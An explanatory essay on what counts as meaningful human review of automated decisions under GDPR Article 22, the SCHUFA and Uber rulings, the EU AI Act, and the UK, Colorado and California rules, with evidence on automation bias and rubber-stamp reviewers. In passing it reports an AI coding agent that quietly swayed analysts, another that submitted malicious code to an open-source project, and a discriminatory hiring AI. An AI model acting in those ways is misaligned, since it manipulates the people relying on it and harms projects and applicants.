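Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious consequences for them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

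The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person, because a decision that someone takes with a machine's help falls outside the article. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities warned that organisations could not avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". They said a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement.

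The EU's Court of Justice then extended the article to companies that only supply a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to people with low scores.

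After this ruling, a loan refusal can still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs it. But the court didn't say how much reliance on the score is too much, and a high rate of agreement with the score doesn't show how much employees relied on it. A bank that carefully examined each applicant's income might also refuse nearly everyone with a low score, because most of them couldn't afford the loan. A judge would need to know what the employees looked at to distinguish that bank from one that just followed the score.

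### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

A case against Uber depended on that kind of evidence. The company had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal for suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków had investigated, and that two employees had to agree before a driver permanently lost an account. In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, accepted this as human involvement.

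The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that decision in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained their qualifications or how much their work affected the outcome.

The lower court had accepted a description of the procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence about the people who carried it out. Requiring two employees to agree is no stricter than relying on one if both simply accept what the software reports. Hospitals' checklist records had the same weakness, as they showed only that a procedure existed and that somebody had ticked the boxes.

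In a separate case, the Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber a much larger sum, €824,990,000, for fully automated decisions about drivers, according to Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*. Software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud and permanently deactivated some for persistently low ratings. The authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers about these decisions, but says the violations have stopped. Uber is appealing, and says that people are involved in the decisions today and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

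Hennis argues that a company can't pass this duty to its software supplier, because the supplier's documents are evidence about the tool and don't show whether anyone looked at its output before it affected a worker. That is right, but after the SCHUFA judgment a supplier can also owe the duty if its score largely determines the decision.

### The British test

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

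The Act also lets organisations make more decisions automatically. Most automated decisions no longer require a contract, a specific law or consent, although stricter limits remain for those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

This weakens the incentive to employ a token reviewer. A British lender can openly automate its decisions and deal with complaints afterwards. But the safeguards cost money, so some lenders may still prefer to claim that a person was involved.

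### Who owes what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system before it makes any decisions. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

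The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera footage. In most cases, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14's goal of making reviewers aware of automation bias is modest. The students in Skitka's flying task knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed it. A provider might try to meet the goal with a warning in the manual, which would do little to help a reviewer who has five seconds per case. Only the deployer can give that reviewer more time. Article 26 doesn't mention time, though a regulator could reasonably count it as part of the "support" that reviewers need.

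McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how companies should meet these requirements, and argues that the systems penalise people who override them. The Act doesn't forbid deployers from ranking their overseers by speed. A regulator could argue that someone who loses pay for overriding the system lacks real authority to do so, but no court has decided this.

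The EU had planned to apply the duties from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

A Colorado law on automated decisions that applies from 1 January 2027 makes companies responsible for proving that a review was independent. It replaces an earlier law that never took effect, and covers decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare if software "materially influences" them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that this means the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

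An employer could easily claim that its recruiters saw a candidate's score but ignored it. Under rules that the state's Attorney General adopted in November, the employer needs evidence for that claim. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main provisions. If software gives someone a rank, score, classification or recommendation, and the employer looks at it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that:

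- the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output;
- the decision-maker had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- the decision-maker had the authority and expertise for such a review;
- the employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

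The presumption determines whether the law covers the software. It doesn't establish that the employer discriminated against anyone. If the law applies, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a person to review the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. The employer must then finish the review within 45 days, without using AI.

Businesses objected to an October draft, which presumed that the software's output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the final decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that this "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption would apply even if a trained reviewer had independently reached the same conclusion as the software.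 Crenshaw also warned that companies would have less reason to have people review decisions.

Under the adopted rule, as Staney describes it, the employer only needs to have reviewed the score, so the first objection still applies. But the employer can rebut the presumption with records that a careful reviewer should be able to produce. The state also has good reason not to accept a reviewer's word, because in the experiment with the one-sided coding agent, few of the analysts it swayed mentioned it.

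That experiment also suggests that the rebuttal may be too easy to make. A manager can read every work sample and still use the score to choose between two similar candidates. An employer would have stronger evidence that the manager judged independently if the manager had recorded a ranking before seeing any scores.

California's rules also take effect on 1 January 2027 but apply to fewer systems. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they cover software only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. In both states, a business that can document a real review may avoid further duties, so it has a reason to produce the documents even if the review was poor.

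Colorado's rules may have no effect for a while. In early December, Staney reported that they were not yet final and that a court order had paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

### Two kinds of appeal

An example in an August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the state has since revised, shows how much the result of a review can depend on the question the reviewer has to answer. A landlord's software recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of past violations of the rental agreement. The tenant has evidence, which the software never had, that investigators cleared her of some of those violations. Running the software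 again would achieve nothing, so the reviewer has to consider her evidence.

In another example, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the shop's threshold.

That may be reasonable for a store card. But a reviewer who asks only whether software followed its rules can't discover that the rules are bad. If an insurer's algorithm consistently underestimated how long patients needed to recover, every such reviewer would confirm that it was working as intended.

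### An override that clerks almost never used

Giving staff the authority to overrule a machine may change little. In Poland's employment offices, advisers could change the category that an algorithm had assigned to a job seeker, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. People in the lowest category were eligible for very little help. Advisers faced the workloads and discouragement from managers that the EDPS described, and some also thought the computer was more objective than they were.

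A court might treat such a low override rate as proof that nobody was reviewing. Whether it is depends on how often the algorithm was wrong. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the total number of outputs they change, so:

**catch rate ≤ override rate / error rate**

If 0.58% of the Polish categories were wrong, the advisers could have corrected every one. If 5% were wrong, they corrected at most about 12% of the errors, and if 20% were wrong, at most 3%. A low override rate is therefore strong evidence against an organisation only when someone has independently estimated the error rate. Estimating it would have been difficult in Poland, because advisers could reasonably disagree about which category suited a person.

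In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have specified in an act of parliament which personal data it could collect for the profiles. The government abandoned the system the following year, but not because of how advisers used it.

### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment to test whether reviewers would prevent discrimination (Gaudeul et al., *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some had an AI that discriminated, and others had one designed to be fair.

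Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those with the fair AI made less gender-biased choices, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also showed a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

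Discrimination is also hard to recognise in a single case. A recruiter who sees the software prefer one man to one woman can usually find a plausible reason for it. The pattern becomes clear only when somebody compares hundreds of recommendations, which no individual reviewer has to do. Even an employer with conscientious reviewers therefore needs to test the recommendations as a group to prevent discrimination.

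### Green's case against oversight rules

Such evidence led the American researcher Ben Green to oppose human oversight as the main safeguard on government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input.

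Green argues that people can't do what these policies expect. They are poor at judging how accurate an algorithm is and at deciding when to override it, and explanations and training haven't reliably solved this. The policies do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and both the agency and its supplier can blame that person for mistakes.

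Whether a weak reviewer makes things worse depends on what the agency would have done without one. Suppose officials working alone make 30 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, an algorithm makes 50, and reviewers catch a fifth of the algorithm's mistakes without adding any, so 40 remain. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the reviewers have prevented ten mistakes. If it adopted the algorithm only because the law allowed it to rely on reviewers, there are ten more mistakes than when officials worked alone.

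Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it. This proposal doesn't depend on his broader claim that people can't oversee algorithms, which is too strong. Students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's study made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy, and a volunteer recognised malicious code that an AI agent submitted to an open-source project. An agency whose reviewers catch mistakes should be able to show this by testing them.

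A fair objection is that such evidence can be hard to gather. A national benefits agency could plant errors in its caseworkers' queues, but a small town with one part-time reviewer might need years to learn much about what share of errors that person catches.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person working with an automated system, such as a reviewer, may take the blame for its failures even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

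One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Elish argues that blaming the pilots obscured automation's part in the crash, which included leaving them with little practice at flying by hand. Bainbridge had warned about this lack of practice in 1983.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, also fits her description, but it shows that the person supervising the machine can share the blame. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little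 about complacency. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

The GDPR and the AI Act place their duties on organisations, so they don't themselves make an individual reviewer liable. A company can still discipline that reviewer, and the records it keeps for the regulator may make this easier. Colorado's August draft would have required a record of the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review and the reasons for the decision, but not of the reviewer's caseload or performance targets. An investigator with only the required records could see that a reviewer spent 40 seconds on a case, but not that a manager allowed 45 seconds.

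### What reviewers provide besides catching errors

Green's critics can reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list others, such as treating people with dignity, justifying a decision, slowing a process down and giving someone responsibility for the result. They argue that lawmakers should specify which purpose a reviewer should serve, because someone who suits one may be useless for another.

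Appeals are the strongest example. The tenant in Colorado had information that the landlord's software lacked, and she needed someone who could listen and change the decision. Appeals also make the reviewer's job easier, because errors are much more common among disputed decisions and each person who objects can point to the likely mistake. Suppose 1% of 1,000 decisions are wrong, half of the people affected by a wrong decision object, and 2% of the others do. The reviewer then gets about 25 cases, five of them wrong, which is an error rate of about 20% instead of 1%.

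The other five people never object, and nobody finds out about them. Most people refused by Medicare Advantage insurers didn't appeal either. To object effectively, people also need to know why they were refused. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's rules, asks for reasons specific to each decision and records of what the reviewers actually considered.

Responsibility is a weaker reason to require a human reviewer. A named official can explain a decision and apologise for it, which software can't. But if that official had 20 seconds and no power to refuse, holding them responsible creates the crumple zone that Elish describes. Responsibility does more good when it is shared by whoever chose the software and set the caseload.

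These replies support having a person hear complaints more than having a person approve every output before it takes effect. A government could accept most of Green's argument about routine approval and still guarantee everyone an appeal to a human.

### If the legal tests became targets

A company that knows which signs a regulator looks for can supply them without improving its reviews:

| Legal sign of a real review | Cheapest way to produce it |
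|---|---|
| Enough time | Keep the file open for the expected number of minutes |
| Authority to override | Put the power in the job description and discourage its use |
| Training | Have every reviewer complete an online course |
| Other information considered | Open the documents, or attach them to the file |
| Decisions that depart from the machine's | Overrule it in cases where little depends on the result |

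Review time is better evidence that someone failed to review a case properly than that they succeeded. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per case would be strong evidence against it under a law that required individual judgement. But Recchia's freelancers had about 20 minutes for each answer and did no better than if they had copied the AI. Staney observes that recruitment teams have always tracked how fast recruiters decide but never how they reach their decisions, so many employers already have timing records that would count against them.

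Poland's advisers had the authority on paper to override the machine, but a regulator could learn more by asking what happened to the last few reviewers who used such authority, and whether doing so affected their pay or performance figures. Training certificates are even weaker evidence of effective review, since doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a language model's wrong advice.

Override rates don't show how carefully reviewers checked, since a reviewer can reverse a correct decision at random or confirm one after an hour of careful work. They are still the most tempting target because they are a single number. Hennis says that reviewers should reach a different outcome from the system's "often enough to prove the route is real", and Colorado accepts decisions that departed from the output as evidence. The August draft went further, stating that a full reversal "indicates that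 human review was meaningful".

Suppose an employer decides that it needs a 2% override rate to satisfy the regulator, and its software is wrong 0.5% of the time. In 1,000 decisions, the software would make five mistakes, but reviewers would have to overrule it 20 times. Even if they caught every mistake, they would also have to overturn 15 correct decisions. NaviHealth's 1% target had the opposite effect, discouraging staff from departing from the algorithm when they had good reason to.

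A company will find it harder to prepare for a judge who asks open questions, as the Amsterdam appeal court did about Uber's employees in Kraków. But companies then can't be sure in advance what will be enough, which is why Crenshaw wanted Colorado to write specific factors into its standard. A regulator could publish the factors and also have qualified people decide a random sample of the company's cases without seeing the machine's output or the reviewer's decision. The company wouldn't know which cases the regulator would choose, so its best preparation would be to review all of them properly.
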